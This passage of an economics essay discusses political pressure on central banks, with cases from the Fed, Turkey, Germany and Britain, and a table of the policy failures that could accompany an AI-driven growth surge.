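Investors have reacted more calmly to public criticism. Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Jawboning the Fed*, used AI models to find 666 cases of politicians publicly pressing the Fed between 1988 and 2025. In 579 of them the politician wanted easier policy. Each such case lowered investors' expected policy rate for the current month by about 0.009 percentage points, equivalent to raising the chance of a quarter-point cut by almost 4 percentage points. The effect disappeared for rates expected more than about three months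 ahead, and expected inflation did not change.

Politicians tend to call for rate cuts when the economy is weakening, and that weakness would lower expected rates anyway. But the effect was larger when the Fed's board was politically aligned with the administration, so investors probably did expect the Fed to give way a little.

The two studies are compatible, because Burns reportedly gave in to Nixon, whereas most public criticism changes little. Investors' calm up to 2025 may also have depended on their belief that the president could not replace the board, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if he did. Carola Binder's data on 118 central banks, which Baretti and colleagues summarise, link pressure for easier policy with higher inflation later.

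Turkey is a more extreme example. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and the bank cut rates while inflation was rising. Inflation reached 85 per cent in October 2022. Expensive energy contributed, but the cuts and the collapse of the lira made inflation much worse.

### How much control politicians should have

The best argument for more political control is that monetary policy involves choices about who gains and who loses. For example, an inflation target and a spending target divide the benefits of a productivity surge differently between borrowers and lenders. Voters can reasonably expect a say in that choice.

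Independent officials can also make terrible mistakes. Germany's central bank gained legal independence in 1922, and hyperinflation followed a year later. The Fed let the US money supply collapse after 1929. An elected president, Franklin Roosevelt, took the dollar off gold in 1933. Prices then recovered, and output grew more than 9 per cent a year for four years. His bank rescue and other policies helped too, but officials committed to the old rules would probably have acted later.

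The central bank and the government would also have to work together in an automation slump, or if growth of 30 per cent a year made a new target necessary. If the bank insisted on the old target while millions of people lost their jobs, it could discredit central bank independence altogether.

None of this is a good reason for a president to set the interest rate. Politicians face elections before most of the inflation from a rate cut arrives, and investors who expect politically motivated cuts will demand higher long-term rates. The best arrangement is for elected representatives to choose the goal openly and for the central bank to decide how to meet it.

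Britain comes close to this. The government sets the inflation target and, in extreme economic circumstances, can also give the Bank of England orders on monetary policy, though the orders lapse unless Parliament approves them. It has never used this power. A public override lets voters see who is responsible, unlike private calls and threats of dismissal.

### Applying the four tests

The table covers six failures that could accompany an AI surge. The speeds are rough estimates for growth of up to about 6 per cent a year.

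| Failure | How it reaches households, and how many | Speed | Can policy reverse it? | Effect on trust | First warning sign | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation from easing too soon (Setting the policy rate as the surge arrives) | Higher prices for everyone; savers and people on fixed incomes lose most | One to two years | Inflation yes, perhaps at the cost of a recession; lost savings rarely | People doubt the central bank, especially if it seems to have obeyed politicians | Strong borrowing and rising prices for scarce inputs | Central bank |
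| Needless unemployment from easing too late (same section) | Lost jobs, usually for a few per cent of workers | Months to a year | Mostly, if rate cuts come early and there is room for them | People blame the central bank for an avoidable loss | Hiring weakens while inflation is below target | Central bank, with help from the government near the zero lower bound |
| Automation slump (Supporting jobs and spending when income moves from wages to capital) | Lost wages in exposed occupations, then lost sales elsewhere; possibly tens of millions of people | One to several years | Spending yes; old occupations often no | Depends on whether the government shares the gains | Consumer spending lags behind output as vacancies fall | Government first, supported by the central bank |
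| Credit crash (Restraining a boom in credit and share prices) | Losses for shareholders, then for borrowers and workers; for nearly everyone if banks fail | Days to months | Panic yes; bankruptcies and lost homes only slowly | Rescues of rich investors cause anger | Sound firms cannot renew their loans | Central bank and regulators, then the finance ministry |
| Public debt crisis (Carrying old debts, private and public) | Higher taxes, lower pensions and losses on bonds, for most households | Years to build up, days to break out | Only slowly, and usually with losses for someone | The government breaks promises just when people need its help | Bond yields and expected inflation rise after a rate cut | Government and parliament; the central bank can only buy time |
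| Currency crisis (Keeping currencies stable when countries gain unequally) | Expensive imports for everyone; ruin for many who owe dollars | Days to weeks | Exports often recover; lost savings and failed firms may not | Collapses if the government freezes deposits | Reserves fall month after month | Government and central bank, often with the IMF |

Central bank independence protects best against the failure in the first row. It gives little protection against an automation slump or a currency crisis. It could make the second failure worse if officials were slow to recognise a surge and nobody could challenge them.

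One failure can also lead to another, as when Ireland's property crash became a public debt crisis. Each stage affects more households, and the institutions that have to respond may already have lost some of the public's trust.

Central banks publish far more about prices and credit than about trust, although surveys can measure it. During the euro debt crisis, the EU's Eurobarometer survey found that more people distrusted the European Central Bank than trusted it. Low trust did not bring down the euro, partly because deposits in most countries stayed available and the ECB could still act. The danger is greater when trust falls while households are losing savings or jobs and the institution that should help them has no room to cut rates or borrow.
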